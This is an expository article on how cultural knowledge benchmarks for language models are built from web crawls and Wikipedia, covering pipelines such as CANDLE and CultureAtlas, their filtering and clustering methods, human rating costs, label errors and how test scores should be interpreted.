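# Building cultural benchmarks for language models from web sources: methods, coverage and contamination

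## What a cultural benchmark measures and why builders turn to the web

A cultural benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for scoring what a language model knows about the customs, norms, objects or everyday facts of particular groups of people. One example is CultureAtlas, which Fung, Zhao and colleagues (2024) made from Wikipedia pages and presented in *No Culture Left Behind*. The model being tested reads a single statement and answers true or false. One true statement is that married people in southern China give red envelopes at Chinese New Year to unmarried people, most of them children. A false one, made up by a language model, is that Chinese students customarily give their teachers red envelopes with handwritten thank-you notes at the end of each school term.

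Builders take a right answer as evidence that the model has learned the custom, and a high score over thousands of items as evidence that it will work for users from the places concerned. Both inferences are less reliable than they look. Random guessing gets about half of all true-or-false items right. A model might also reject the sentence about thank-you notes because it sounds invented, without having learned anything about red envelopes. And a model can contain a fact without using it. Nguyen, Razniewski and Weikum (2024), in *Cultural Commonsense Knowledge for Intercultural Dialogues*, used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now long out of date, to generate cultural facts, including that tipping is uncommon in Japan and can seem rude. They then gave the same model a restaurant scene in Tokyo, where an American wants to leave 10,000 yen for an 8,000-yen bill, and asked for his Japanese friend's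 reply. In the model's reply, the friend thanked him for the generous tip. When the researchers added the fact about tipping to the prompt, the friend told him to pay just the 8,000 yen.

Newer models still have a related problem. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares models' estimates with survey answers, and every model estimated less variation between societies than the survey measured. Prompting in the local language removed between 22% and 69% of the shortfall. Such a model could answer many individual items correctly and still understate the differences between societies.

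Models pick up most of what they know about customs in pre-training, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text across an enormous corpus. *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models* (Pawar, Park and colleagues, 2024) lists Wikipedia and collections of processed text from public web archives, such as CC100 and mC4, as the usual multilingual corpora. A custom that nobody has written about is therefore hard for a model to learn. Researchers call a culture higher-resource or lower-resource depending on how much digital text exists about it, and the imbalance carries over into the benchmarks. Many benchmarks come from the same web as the corpora, so a model may already have been trained on the page a question came from.

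### Who counts as a culture

Builders make these benchmarks from cultural assertions, each a single sentence stating a general practice or belief of a named group, such as "Japanese diners do not tip". Nguyen and colleagues write each assertion as a triple $(c; g; s)$ of a concept, a cultural group and a statement, which in this example is (tipping; Japan; not a common practice). Specifying $g$ is awkward because somebody has to decide which populations count as groups.

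Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, read 90 papers published between 2020 and 2024 and found that none explicitly defined culture. Instead, the papers defined it implicitly through the data they chose. The survey calls the features that stand in for culture proxies, and separates demographic proxies (country, language, religion, ethnicity) from semantic ones (food, kinship terms, etiquette). A question about festivals in Indonesia uses a demographic proxy, the country, and a semantic one, festivals. Of the 90 papers, 37 used region as the demographic proxy, 35 used language, and 17 used both. A larger and later survey, *CultureMine* (2026) by Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, puts language at 72.8%, country or region at 22.2%, and everything else at 5%. The two counts don't show a trend, because *CultureMine* also includes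 a lot of translation research, where language is the natural label. In both surveys, religion, ethnicity and class are seldom the main proxy.

Builders have decent practical reasons for using broad cultural categories. Nationality makes it feasible to cover many cultures at once, as Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) note in *Culture is Not Trivia*. Adilazuarda and colleagues call the usual contrast between "Western" and other cultures sociologically problematic, but useful for showing that models know less about non-Western cultures.

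A country label can hide regional differences. Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen (2024) point out in *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* that tofu pudding is typically sweet in southern China and salty in the north, so an item about how "the Chinese" eat it has no single right answer. Some benchmarks use even cruder groupings. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), who examined 20 benchmarks in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, criticise one for pooling Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label and another for treating Arabic as "Middle Eastern culture". Caste hardly figures in the literature, and Adilazuarda and colleagues attribute this to a list of categories that follows Western debates about diversity. In 28% of the 57 papers that Zhou and colleagues checked, the researchers acknowledged that their proxy was too coarse to capture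 variation within a group.

Finer labels help capture differences within a country, such as how people eat tofu pudding. Fung and colleagues tag each assertion, where the text allows, with a province or city, an ethnic group, a religion, and the age, gender, marital status and occupation of the people involved. These labels don't address a deeper objection from anthropology, that cultural assertions are thin descriptions by construction. A thin description records from outside that people of type X do Y, while a thick description adds the people's own account of why they do it and what it means to them. A benchmark made of thin descriptions treats culture as a stock of facts to recall, a framing that AlKhamissi and colleagues call culture-as-knowledge.

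Zhou and colleagues go further and argue that facts mined from text about cultures can only be stereotypes. In their example, a Midwesterner who orders a "pop" reveals where they come from without remarking on it, while a web page stating that Midwesterners say "pop" records an association that people have noticed and now talk about. Mining for assertions collects these associations and misses whatever people do without comment. It can also preserve an image after the practice has faded. People still describe "authentic" Pittsburghers in terms drawn from the city's industrial working class, though many residents now work in hospitals and universities.

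"Stereotype" is a technical term here that includes true associations, and Zhou and colleagues don't dismiss the datasets. But their argument does seem to change what a right answer means. A right answer shows that the model reproduces a widely circulated description. The text alone can't settle how closely that description matches what people do.

### From source text to test item

Builders draw on five kinds of source:

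- A web crawl is a bulk copy of web pages, and Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues (2022) used one for CANDLE, the collection they describe in *Extracting Cultural Commonsense Knowledge at Scale*.
- Wikipedia, the source of CultureAtlas, offers cleaner text that volunteer editors have already argued over.
- Television and film show characters keeping and breaking norms in conversation.
- Social media hold people's own remarks about customs, which, according to *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026), a resource called CultureBank gathers from TikTok and Reddit.
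- Another language model can write assertions on request, as GPT-3.5 did for MANGO, the collection that includes the tipping example.

After choosing a source, most projects follow roughly the same route, and a handful of tools recur along it.

Filtering comes first, because most text says nothing general about any group. "Germans like their currywurst" is a usable sentence. "I visited Germany to eat currywurst" is an anecdote, and CANDLE's grammatical rules are there to throw such sentences out. Sorting the remainder by topic would normally require thousands of hand-labelled examples. CANDLE avoids that with textual entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence implies another. A model trained on this task receives the candidate sentence as premise and "This text is about drinks" as hypothesis, and the probability it assigns to the implication serves as the topic score:

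$$P[\text{sentence} \in \text{drinks}] = P[\text{premise} \Rightarrow \text{hypothesis}]$$

A sentence about German beer festivals scores high for drinks and perhaps for traditions. The filter drops it if it also scores high for an unwanted topic such as politics or business.

The next step is knowledge extraction, which turns running text into separate statements that a builder can store and check. A sentence beginning "They also wear it at weddings" is unusable until "they" and "it" are replaced with what they refer to. Builders increasingly use a language model for this work. Fung and colleagues use one to fill in the cultural labels as well. Their prompt contains the assertion followed by a direct question, such as which gender the sentence mentions or implies, with "N/A" among the permitted answers.

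The same custom turns up many times in different words, so the third job is merging duplicates. Software converts each sentence into a text embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert},$$

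which is 1 when the two point the same way and near 0 when they have little in common. A clustering algorithm then groups the neighbours. The version in CANDLE and MANGO starts with every sentence on its own and keeps joining the closest groups until the remaining ones are too far apart. "Fried rice is a popular Chinese dish" and "Fried rice is a famous dish from China" end up together, and a language model writes one summary sentence for the cluster. The size of a cluster is informative too. CANDLE's 1.1 million sentences fall into 60,000 clusters, about 18 each on average, and the number of separate source sentences behind an assertion is its support.

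Similarity of this sort reflects shared topic better than relevance. Nguyen and colleagues searched MANGO for facts relevant to a scene in which an Argentine greets a Korean friend with a pat on the back. The top result, with a similarity score of 0.5216, was about the polite way to beckon someone in South Korea. The assertion about patting people on the back came second, at 0.5201.

The builder then needs questions. An assertion can serve as a true-or-false item almost unchanged, but the benchmark also needs false assertions. Having a model write these, or any other part of a benchmark, is synthetic generation. One assertion can also yield several questions. *CultureScope* (2025), an automatically built benchmark, has 11,962 pieces of cultural knowledge and about 44,100 questions. Items made from assertions are distilled items because they condense existing material, whereas a person writing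 from scratch starts with what they know. Question format can cause problems for both kinds. People wrote the questions in *CulturalBench* (2024), and the models tested often struggled when several answers were correct, as with the utensils that Chinese people usually use. The models tended to choose only one.

Checking comes last and is usually the least thorough step. A language model may act as judge, as it did for CultureAtlas, where Fung and colleagues had GPT-4 read each invented norm and discarded those it judged absurd or very hard to believe. They also ran an automatic web search for text that would make a "false" norm true. They then showed ten random examples from each processing step to five people familiar with the cultures. Ten examples can reveal a step that fails half the time, but they can hardly distinguish a 5% error rate from a 15% one, a difference of 1,000 items in a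 test set of 10,000.

### The price of asking people

Builders can instead ask members of each culture. Pawar and colleagues reviewed more than 300 papers and sorted dataset creation into automatic pipelines, semi-automatic pipelines with people in the loop, and manual work from scratch. They call manual work the gold standard for quality, and it captures everyday knowledge that seldom appears online. But it takes time and money, so the datasets stay small. Contributors can also be hard to find. For one benchmark, builders had to recruit North Korean contributors directly because there were too few to use a crowdsourcing platform.

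Human verification quickly becomes impractical as a benchmark covers more cultures. CulturalBench has 1,696 questions on 45 regions, and five people verified each question. CultureAtlas covers 2,557 ethnolinguistic groups. At the same rate, covering all of those groups would take roughly 96,000 questions and 480,000 verifications.

Generating assertions about cultures costs far less than paying people to rate them. In January 2024 Nguyen and colleagues paid $71 to generate the raw assertions for MANGO, or 12 cents per thousand, and $41 to summarise the clusters. The run could finish in under five hours and produced 167,396 assertions under about 11,000 cultural labels. To judge quality, they paid crowd workers 30 cents for every five assertions and had three workers rate each one, which came to 18 cents per assertion, 1,500 times the cost of generating a raw one. Rating the entire collection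 at that price would have cost about $30,000, so they rated a sample of 300. Spending more would not have solved every problem, because most workers on the platform they used, Amazon Mechanical Turk, come from the United States or India, and a fifth of the raters reported being unfamiliar with the cultures in question. The instructions told those raters to look things up on the internet.

Most builders mix methods. Chakraborty and colleagues analysed 320 papers that present cultural datasets and found four ways of making them: collecting data from people, adapting existing text and images, building on cultural research, and generating data synthetically. In one of the two most common combinations, people write or check questions based on books, websites and similar material. In the other, a language model expands or restructures material from people or existing sources. The survey draws mainly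 on the archive of the computational-linguistics conferences, so it probably undercounts projects like CANDLE and MANGO, which appeared elsewhere.

The datasets drew on social science least often. Few start from an established theory of cultural values or from an instrument such as the World Values Survey, which puts standard questions to people in many countries. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the field relies more on coarse proxies than on such frameworks, giving up conceptual precision for scale and convenience. That choice is understandable given the prices above.

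It is also not obvious that borrowing a survey would fix much. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) takes one well-known framework, the Inglehart-Welzel map of cultural values, and asks how much of the variation in models' answers deserves a cultural reading. For each model $m$ and question $q$ it computes a noise-to-signal ratio,

$$\text{NSR}(m,q) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}},$$

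where the top line adds the spread from random variation between runs to the spread from rewording the prompt, and the bottom line is the spread between models. Above 1, noise swamps the differences that a cultural interpretation depends on. A large share of the model-question pairs failed that test.

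## Filtering a web crawl down to cultural statements

CANDLE is a collection of cultural assertions that Nguyen and colleagues extracted from C4, a public set of 365 million English web pages. C4 is a subset of a larger crawl, with duplicates, source code, offensive pages and near-empty pages removed. It still holds about 8 billion sentences, and hardly any of them describe a custom.

The researchers supplied two lists. One names 386 cultural groups: 272 places (countries, continents, wider regions and US states), 14 religions and 100 occupations. The other names the facets of culture to look for, which for places and religions are food, drinks, clothing, rituals and traditions. Six modules then do the filtering. For the 196 countries and the facet of food, they had this effect:

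| Module | What remains | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 8 billion sentences | 2 days of grammatical preprocessing |
| Finding group names | 300 million sentences | 2 hours |
| Rejecting non-generic sentences | 13 million sentences | 2 hours |
| Sorting by facet | 769,000 sentences | 4 hours |
| Clustering | 42,000 clusters | 4 hours |
| Extracting concepts | 12,400 concepts, attached to the clusters | under 5 minutes |
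| Ranking and post-filtering | 8,800 clusters | under 5 minutes |

About one sentence in 10,000 reaches clustering, and the final 8,800 clusters average 45 per country. Most of the discarded sentences are rightly removed, but each module also removes good ones, which tend to be of a particular kind.

### Names, generic sentences and facets

The first module keeps sentences that mention one of the groups. It uses named entity recognition, software that marks the names of places, nationalities and religions in text, and a list of 705 alternative country names such as "the States". For occupations, it only looks for a matching phrase. The matching is deliberately broad because later modules can remove mistakes. But some mistakes are hard to remove. For example, a name match can't distinguish Georgia the country from Georgia the US state, and both are on the list.

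People writing for readers in their own country seldom name it. If a Kenyan food blogger writes "we eat ugali with our hands", this first step discards the sentence, but it keeps a tourist's "Kenyans eat ugali with their hands". CANDLE therefore leans towards text written by or for outsiders, which supports Zhou and colleagues' objection to mining.

The second module looks for generic sentences, which state what a group does in general. Nguyen and colleagues borrowed 27 hand-written rules from GenericsKB, an earlier collection of general statements about things like trees and birds. The rules require a sentence to be short, start with a capital letter, end with a full stop and have a noun somewhere before its main verb.

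Several of the rules would have removed useful cultural statements. One rejects any sentence that opens with a determiner, such as "The Chinese use chopsticks to eat their food". Another rejects sentences whose main verb is in the past tense, including most statements about old traditions. A third rejects sentences that name a person, which would have excluded every statement about Buddha or Jesus. The researchers turned off each of these rules, and others like them, for the domains and facets where it removed useful statements.

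Switching off rules couldn't recover customs that people convey through anecdotes. A reader can learn a good deal about Korean dining customs from "My Korean grandmother never let us start eating before she did", but it is a personal memory, which this module is designed to remove. Customs that take two sentences to explain are also lost, because an assertion in CANDLE is by definition a single sentence.

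Sorting by facet comes next. The entailment model, a version of the language model BART, scores each sentence for every facet and for the unwanted topics, which Nguyen and colleagues call counter-labels. A sentence enters facet $F$ only if it passes two thresholds:

$$P[\text{sentence} \in F] \ge 0.5 \quad \text{and} \quad P[\text{sentence} \in \tilde{F}] \le 0.3 \ \text{ for every counter-label } \tilde{F}$$

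Suppose the model scores the sentence "Japanese colleagues pour each other's beer at company dinners" 0.9 for drinks and 0.4 for business (invented numbers). The sentence passes the first threshold, but its business score is too high for the second, so the filter discards it. Business and politics are both counter-labels, so the filter may discard any custom related to work or voting. The sentences that pass are mostly on topic. Crowd workers rated 500 country assertions for relevance to their facet on a scale from 0 to 2, and the average was 1.46.

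### Clusters and concepts

The fourth module merges sentences that say the same thing, separately for each group and facet. Here the details matter more than one might expect. CANDLE scales every embedding to length one and measures the straight-line distance between them, which for two sentences with cosine similarity $c$ is $\sqrt{2-2c}$. It then applies Ward's method, which at each step joins the two clusters whose union adds the least spread. In its standard form, the cost of joining clusters $A$ and $B$ with centres $m_A$ and $m_B$ is

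$$d(A,B) = \sqrt{\frac{2\,|A|\,|B|}{|A|+|B|}}\;\lVert m_A - m_B \rVert$$

and CANDLE stops joining when this cost exceeds 1.5. For two single sentences the cost is just the distance between them, and a distance of 1.5 corresponds to a cosine similarity of about −0.13. Two sentences about the same country's clothing will almost never be that unlike. For two clusters of 18 sentences each, the centres must lie within about 0.35 of each other. So the same cut-off that produces tight clusters for a country with plenty of text can lump different customs together for a country with a handful of sentences.

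A small GPT-3 model writes a summary sentence for each cluster of at least three sentences, up to the 500 largest clusters per group and facet. A custom that two web pages describe accurately is therefore lost. The researchers also capped the input at 50,000 sentences per group and facet, because the computation needed for clustering grows with the cube of the number of sentences. Only 15 of the 386 groups had that much text.

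Concept extraction picks out words and phrases of up to three words that occur in more than 60% of a cluster's sentences, excluding the group's name and common function words. If both "soup" and "miso soup" qualify, only the longer phrase is kept. Varied spelling can keep a term from qualifying. In a cluster of five sentences, if three writers spell a dish one way and two spell it another, the more common spelling reaches exactly 60%, which isn't enough. A later rule deletes clusters that have no concept.

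Counting words also produces concepts that aren't cultural. Sahoo, Brahma and Desarkar (2025), in *DIWALI*, a collection of cultural items for India, inspected CANDLE's Indian concepts by hand and found some under the wrong facet, such as "Light", "Africa" and "Nepal" under rituals. The assertions behind these concepts may still be true, since "Light" could come from a good cluster about lamps at a festival, but the concepts are misleading when used on their own.

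### Ranking what is left

Plenty of platitudes survive up to this point, since people often write that Chinese food is good. The last module ranks the clusters by what Nguyen and colleagues call interestingness, the average of four scores between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(\text{frequency} + \text{distinctiveness} + \text{specificity} + \text{domain relevance})$$

Frequency is the cluster's size, rescaled against the smallest and largest clusters for the same group and facet. Specificity is the share of nouns in the summary sentence. Domain relevance is the average probability that the entailment model gave the cluster's members.

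Distinctiveness takes more work. It borrows the idea of inverse document frequency from search engines, where a word that occurs in few documents is worth more than a word that occurs in most of them. For a cluster $c$, compared with all clusters $c'$ in the same facet and domain (food across all countries, say),

$$\text{IDF}(c) = \frac{\sum_{c'} \text{size}(c')}{\sum_{c'} \text{size}(c')\,\sigma(c,c')}$$

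where $\sigma(c,c')$ is 1 if the two summary sentences have a similarity of at least 0.8, and 0 otherwise. Before comparing them, the software masks the names of the groups, so that "tea is popular in Turkey" and "tea is popular in Kenya" count as the same statement.

In a hypothetical facet with 1,000 assertions, if $c$ and the clusters similar to it hold 10 assertions in total, the ratio is $1000/10 = 100$. If a cluster about tea and the clusters similar to it hold 400, the ratio is $1000/400 = 2.5$. CANDLE then takes logarithms, which reduces the fortyfold gap to a fivefold one (4.6 against 0.9 with natural logarithms), and rescales the results to between 0 and 1. A custom that many countries share, such as taking off one's shoes at the door, scores low for all of them, even though a visitor would need to know it in each.

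Weighting the four parts equally lets platitudes rank higher than the formula for distinctiveness suggests. One of CANDLE's assertions about Chinese clothing is that only the emperor could wear yellow in ancient China. With hypothetical scores of 0.1 for frequency, 0.9 for distinctiveness, 0.23 for specificity and 0.8 for relevance, it would average 0.51. "Chinese clothes are beautiful" would rank above it, averaging 0.56 with scores of 1.0, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.9.

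Post-filtering then removes about four-fifths of the food clusters. It drops those without a concept, those in which more than two-thirds of the sentences are identical, and those that draw on too few websites. It also applies some 200 text patterns that one engineer wrote in a day. These remove sentences containing "the menu" or "the restaurant", which are probably advertisements, and animal breeds such as the German Shepherd. These filters are sensible guesses, but they predictably remove some cultural statements too, such as a sentence about who pays the bill at the restaurant in a given country, or a custom that only one specialist website has documented.

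CANDLE covers the facets unevenly. For places, it has 13,606 clusters on traditions and 12,981 on food, but only 1,237 on clothing, an average of fewer than five per place.

### How people rated the result

Nguyen and colleagues compared CANDLE with three earlier collections. The first has 225 assertions, which Acharya and colleagues collected by asking crowd workers about rituals such as weddings and birthdays. Quasimodo is a large collection of general commonsense knowledge, some of it cultural, from search queries and question-and-answer forums. StereoKG contains stereotypes from social media. For 100 random assertions from each collection, three crowd workers rated, from 0 (no) to 2 (yes), whether each assertion was generally true (plausibility), whether they had heard it before (commonality) and whether it set the group apart from others (distinctiveness). The last column gives the share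 of assertions that at least one worker found offensive.

| Collection | Plausibility | Commonality | Distinctiveness | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acharya and colleagues | 1.32 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 2% |
| StereoKG | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 18% |
| Quasimodo | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 13% |
| CANDLE, source sentences | 1.21 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 1% |
| CANDLE, cluster summaries | 1.50 | 1.15 | 1.03 | 1% |

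CANDLE's summaries score highest on both plausibility and distinctiveness, with a wide margin on distinctiveness. They also score higher than the sentences they summarise on every measure. This is a good argument for clustering, but it means that a language model wrote the sentences in the best version of the collection, and they may not appear on any web page.

The comparison covered only the five countries in StereoKG, which are the United States, China, India, Germany and France. For Acharya and colleagues, it covered only the United States and India. All five are easy cases for a web crawl. A separate comparison with GPT-3 used a sample of CANDLE from all 196 countries, and that sample scored 1.25 for plausibility and 0.89 for distinctiveness. The ratings are also uncertain. Agreement between raters was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the instructions encouraged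 workers to search the web for customs they didn't know, which can easily turn up the pages the assertions came from.

### Turning a store of assertions into a test

CANDLE is a knowledge base, a searchable store of separate statements meant to supply facts to other software. The same Max Planck group had already built one from the same crawl, containing 2 million general assertions, such as (bus, carries, passengers), about 10,000 everyday concepts (Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues, 2021, *Refined Commonsense Knowledge from Large-Scale Web Contents*). In one experiment with CANDLE, Nguyen and colleagues tested GPT-3 on 500 multiple-choice questions from online culture quizzes. It got 77.0% right unaided and 81.4% when the prompt included the two CANDLE assertions most similar to the question.

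Turning a knowledge base into a benchmark requires splitting each assertion into a question and an answer, and setting a rule for marking replies. A true-or-false test also needs false statements, or a model that always answers "true" gets full marks. Errors matter more in a benchmark. A search that returns one bad assertion among several good ones may do little harm, whereas a bad test item causes a correct answer to be marked wrong. In a separate evaluation of CANDLE's geographical assertions, 16% of the plausibility ratings were zero. If those ratings are right, a model with perfect knowledge would score only about 84% on a test that treated all such assertions as true.

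Nguyen and colleagues played "guess the country" with GPT-3. Given five assertions with the country's name blanked out, the model named the right country 75.4% of the time. The researchers took this as a sign that the assertions were informative. To use the game as a benchmark, one would have to assume that the assertions are correct and treat the score as a measure of the model.

In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense*, Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2024) took assertions with high interestingness scores about China, India, Iran, Kenya and the United States, masked the country or nationality, and asked models to fill the gap. Kenya had far fewer assertions than the others, so they cut every country down to the same number. They also translated the items into each country's main language, but about 30% failed at this step because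 the translation dropped the country or nationality. For example, "Chinese bok choy" became "bok choy". That left 700 items.

GPT-4, the strongest model tested but long since superseded, got 90% right for India, 80% for China, 70% for the United States, 62% for Iran and 45% for Kenya when asked in English. Shen and colleagues note that the items differ in difficulty, so these scores don't show that GPT-4 knew less about the United States than about India. "Ayurveda is a traditional ___ system of medicine" has one answer, while "___ spend a lot of money on clothes every year" is meant to describe Americans but could describe nearly anyone with money. That second sentence had a high interestingness score, so the ranking doesn't reliably keep platitudes out. GPT-4 did better on Kenya in Swahili, at 61%, but the language of the sentence already hints at the answer.

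Masking the concept instead of the country gives a more natural question. In *CulTrace*, Yu, Arora and colleagues (2025) started from 23,421 assertions that three of them had earlier helped select from CANDLE as specific and distinctive. They sampled 1,967 on ten countries and dropped those that didn't contain their concept word for word. They then had a language model turn the remaining 1,916 into questions, with instructions to keep every clue, add no facts, and never include the answer or a near-synonym. For example, an assertion describing sangria as a Spanish cocktail of wine and fresh fruit became a question that repeats the description and asks which drink it fits.

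The concept that CANDLE picks by counting words thus becomes the expected answer, and stray concepts like those Sahoo and colleagues found could become wrong answers. The researchers checked the converted questions by hand, mainly for coherence and for wording that gave away the answer. CANDLE's thin coverage of clothing also carries over, with 87 questions on clothing and 585 on food.

Yu and colleagues used the questions to study what happens inside models rather than to rank them. They trained decoders to put the internal state of each layer into words, and noted the first layer at which the right country appeared. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, that layer averaged 12.0 for the United States and 17.4 for Nepal. Earlier tests found a gap between countries in models' answers, and a similar gap appears in their internal processing, at least in models of this size.

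Because the first module requires a group's name, every assertion in CANDLE reveals its country. This was a problem for Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, where they looked for the internal features of a model that best predict which country a sentence is about. With CANDLE alone, 14.11% of the features they selected came from the model's earliest layer, which mostly registers individual words such as "Canadian". The share fell to 0.17% after they added assertions written by GPT-4.1 without country names. They also found many statements too trivial to be useful, such as "Canadian whisky is made in Canada". When they required at least 500 assertions per country, only 22 countries and UK nations remained, and Egypt was the only one in Africa.

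CANDLE can also be used to score model output. Sahoo and colleagues asked small open models to rewrite American school maths problems for Indian readers, then counted how many of the substituted items appeared on CANDLE's list of Indian cultural concepts and on a list of their own. For Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, 2.8% of the substitutions exactly matched CANDLE's list and 85.5% matched theirs. Their list is far longer, with 8,817 entries, and includes people's names and places, which CANDLE's five facets leave out. Because maths problems contain many names, and a change from Billy to Rohan would count only on their list, much of the gap probably comes from differences between the lists.

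The most cautious use of CANDLE has people write the questions. Awal, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding*, used its links to collect pictures from the original web pages. People from 11 countries then wrote questions about the pictures, which were meant to be easy for someone from their culture and hard for an outsider. They could open a box to see CANDLE's text, but were supposed to do so only if necessary. This produced 2,378 questions, and people from the same cultures wrote the answers. The annotators could skip any picture that was unfamiliar or irrelevant to their culture. They skipped 19.64% of the pictures, although all of them had passed CANDLE's filters and an automatic check for cultural relevance.

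## Turning Wikipedia and Wikidata into test items

Wikipedia has far less text than a web crawl, but a much larger share of it describes customs. CANDLE kept about one sentence in 10,000 for its food facet, whereas Fung and colleagues kept about one in seven when they built CultureAtlas from Wikipedia pages on cultural topics. A true-or-false test also needs false statements, which Wikipedia doesn't supply. Most of the doubts about CultureAtlas stem from its use of a language model to generate the false statements.

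### Collecting the true statements

Fung and colleagues began with a list of topics, including holidays, dining etiquette, dating and marriage, education, and honorifics (forms of address that show respect). They searched Wikipedia for matching pages on every country, then followed links up to two steps from those pages. The page on red envelopes, for instance, is two links from a page on Chinese holidays, by way of Chinese New Year. Following links turns up customs nobody thought to list, but also brings in irrelevant pages, since a page about a festival may link to a river or a politician.

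They also downloaded the version of each page in the culture's main language and translated it into English. CANDLE used only English pages, so this should capture some of what it missed, namely what people write for readers in their own culture. The method works only where a local-language page exists, and Wikipedia has more pages in some languages than in others.

The collection then shrank as follows:

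| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia pages | 41,000 |
| Sentences on those pages | 907,000 |
| General cultural statements | 127,000 |
| Statements relevant to breaking a norm, with group details | 21,000 |
| Test items | 10,000 |

One filter, like CANDLE's, uses a version of BART to separate general assertions from specific facts or instances, such as how many Chinese universities made a 2020 ranking. Fung and colleagues report that about 52% of sentences counted as general, which would leave about 470,000. Another step must remove roughly 340,000 more, probably a language model prompted to classify whether a sentence is about a norm, a belief or ritual, history, politics or plain fact.

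Fung and colleagues then rewrote the surviving sentences to make sense on their own, adding information from earlier in the same paragraph. A custom that takes two sentences to explain is therefore more likely to be captured here than in CANDLE. The rewriting seems to matter a great deal, since their human judges passed 49.5% of the original sentences and 93.2% of the processed ones. Judges could fail a sentence for an unclear pronoun or for describing something universal, as well as for being wrong.

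Language-model prompts then extracted the group details, using GeoNames as the standard list for places and the ISO 639-3 table of language codes for ethnic groups. The result covers 193 countries, 1,089 states or provinces, 10,436 cities and 2,557 ethnolinguistic groups. The last figure is somewhat doubtful, because the groups include ancient peoples such as the Hittites, Etruscans and Mycenaean Greeks. The count for Notre, a small language of Benin, is 113, against 58 for Javanese, probably because the software picked up the French word "notre" in names such as Notre-Dame.

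### Inventing the false ones

Fung and colleagues made false items by giving a language model a true statement and asking it for false norms on the same topic. The judges accepted 81.1% of the unfiltered items, 90.1% after GPT-4 removed the absurd ones, and 92.0% after a web search for items that happened to be true.

The rise from 81.1% to 90.1% is odd, because absurd statements are almost certainly false, so removing them should leave a larger share of accidental truths. Perhaps the judges also failed statements for being absurd, or the samples of ten were too small. The 1.9 points gained from the web search amount to about a fifth of one statement. A simple average across five judges and ten statements would move in steps of two points, so a figure like 49.5% must come from some other calculation, which Fung and colleagues don't explain.

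The five judges had ties to places such as the United States, China, Korea and India. They agreed with one another fairly well (0.79), but they could hardly speak from experience about Botswana or Bhutan. The web search is also weakest in the cases that most need outside checking. If a language model invents a custom for a small group and the custom turns out to be real, the search can reveal the match only if somebody has described the custom online.

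Some of the published examples have questionable labels. One "false" item is the statement that people in India commonly mix rice with chutney, but people in parts of southern India do eat rice that way. Fung and colleagues count a model's rejection of this statement as a success. Another "false" item describes society in Kuwait City as highly strict about traditions, which is more an opinion than a fact. One "true" item is the claim that Catalonia has a strong social and political consensus behind policies supporting Catalan, which a well-informed person might reasonably reject.

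### The scores

Fung and colleagues report precision, recall and their combination, the F-score. Precision $P$ is the share of the statements a model calls true that have the label "true". Recall $R$ is the share of true statements that the model recognises. Then

$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

These are some of their results, from models that are now of purely historical interest:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F-score |
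|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, chat | 84.2 | 42.1 | 56.1 |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | 63.6 | 77.1 | 69.7 |
| Llama 2 13B, chat with human-preference training | 89.9 | 20.0 | 32.7 |
| Vicuna 7B | 79.6 | 56.8 | 66.3 |
| Vicuna 13B | 67.4 | 81.2 | 73.7 |
| ChatGPT | 95.8 | 90.6 | 93.1 |

The low F-scores are easy to misread. If half the items are true, a program that answers "true" every time has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F-score of 66.7, slightly higher than Vicuna 7B's. The Llama 2 model with an F-score of 32.7 was usually right when it called a statement true, but it labelled only a fifth of the true statements as true, which could reflect a tendency to avoid answering "true" as much as a lack of knowledge.

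ChatGPT's F-score of 93.1 is about as high as a model could get, given the quality of the labels. If a perfect judge agreed with 93.2% of the "true" labels and 92.0% of the "false" ones, matching the human pass rates, its F-score on a balanced test would be about 92.6. This comparison is only rough because the pass rates are imprecise and some of the failed statements were unclear rather than wrong. Still, a model with much better cultural knowledge than ChatGPT could hardly have scored higher.

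Models had not mastered the subject either. *TALES* (2025), a study of how models portray Indian cultures in stories, includes a bank of cultural questions, and much newer models scored lower on it. Six models answered 69.4% to 86.3% of the questions correctly in English and 41.0% to 74.1% in Indian languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in both. Some of the questions require one-word answers, which are much harder to guess than true-or-false answers.

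### Answers that show in the wording

The true statements in CultureAtlas come from Wikipedia's editors and the false ones from a language model, so a model taking the test could score well just by telling the two kinds of writing apart.

The published pairs suggest that wording alone may help separate true statements from false ones. The true statement about Bhutan mentions patterned silk kira "and, more rarely, gho", two garments for special occasions. Its false partner describes "a unique tradition" of wearing robes whose threads carry the blessings of Buddhist monks. The false red-envelope statement adds that the gift symbolises respect and appreciation. Both false statements sound a little like a tourist brochure, and both are longer than their true partners (25 words against 19, and 33 against 24). The processing may also leave cues in the true statements. Two of them begin "In Bhutan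 culture" and "In Argentina culture", probably because software added a missing place name. These few examples aren't enough to tell how common such cues are in the full test set.

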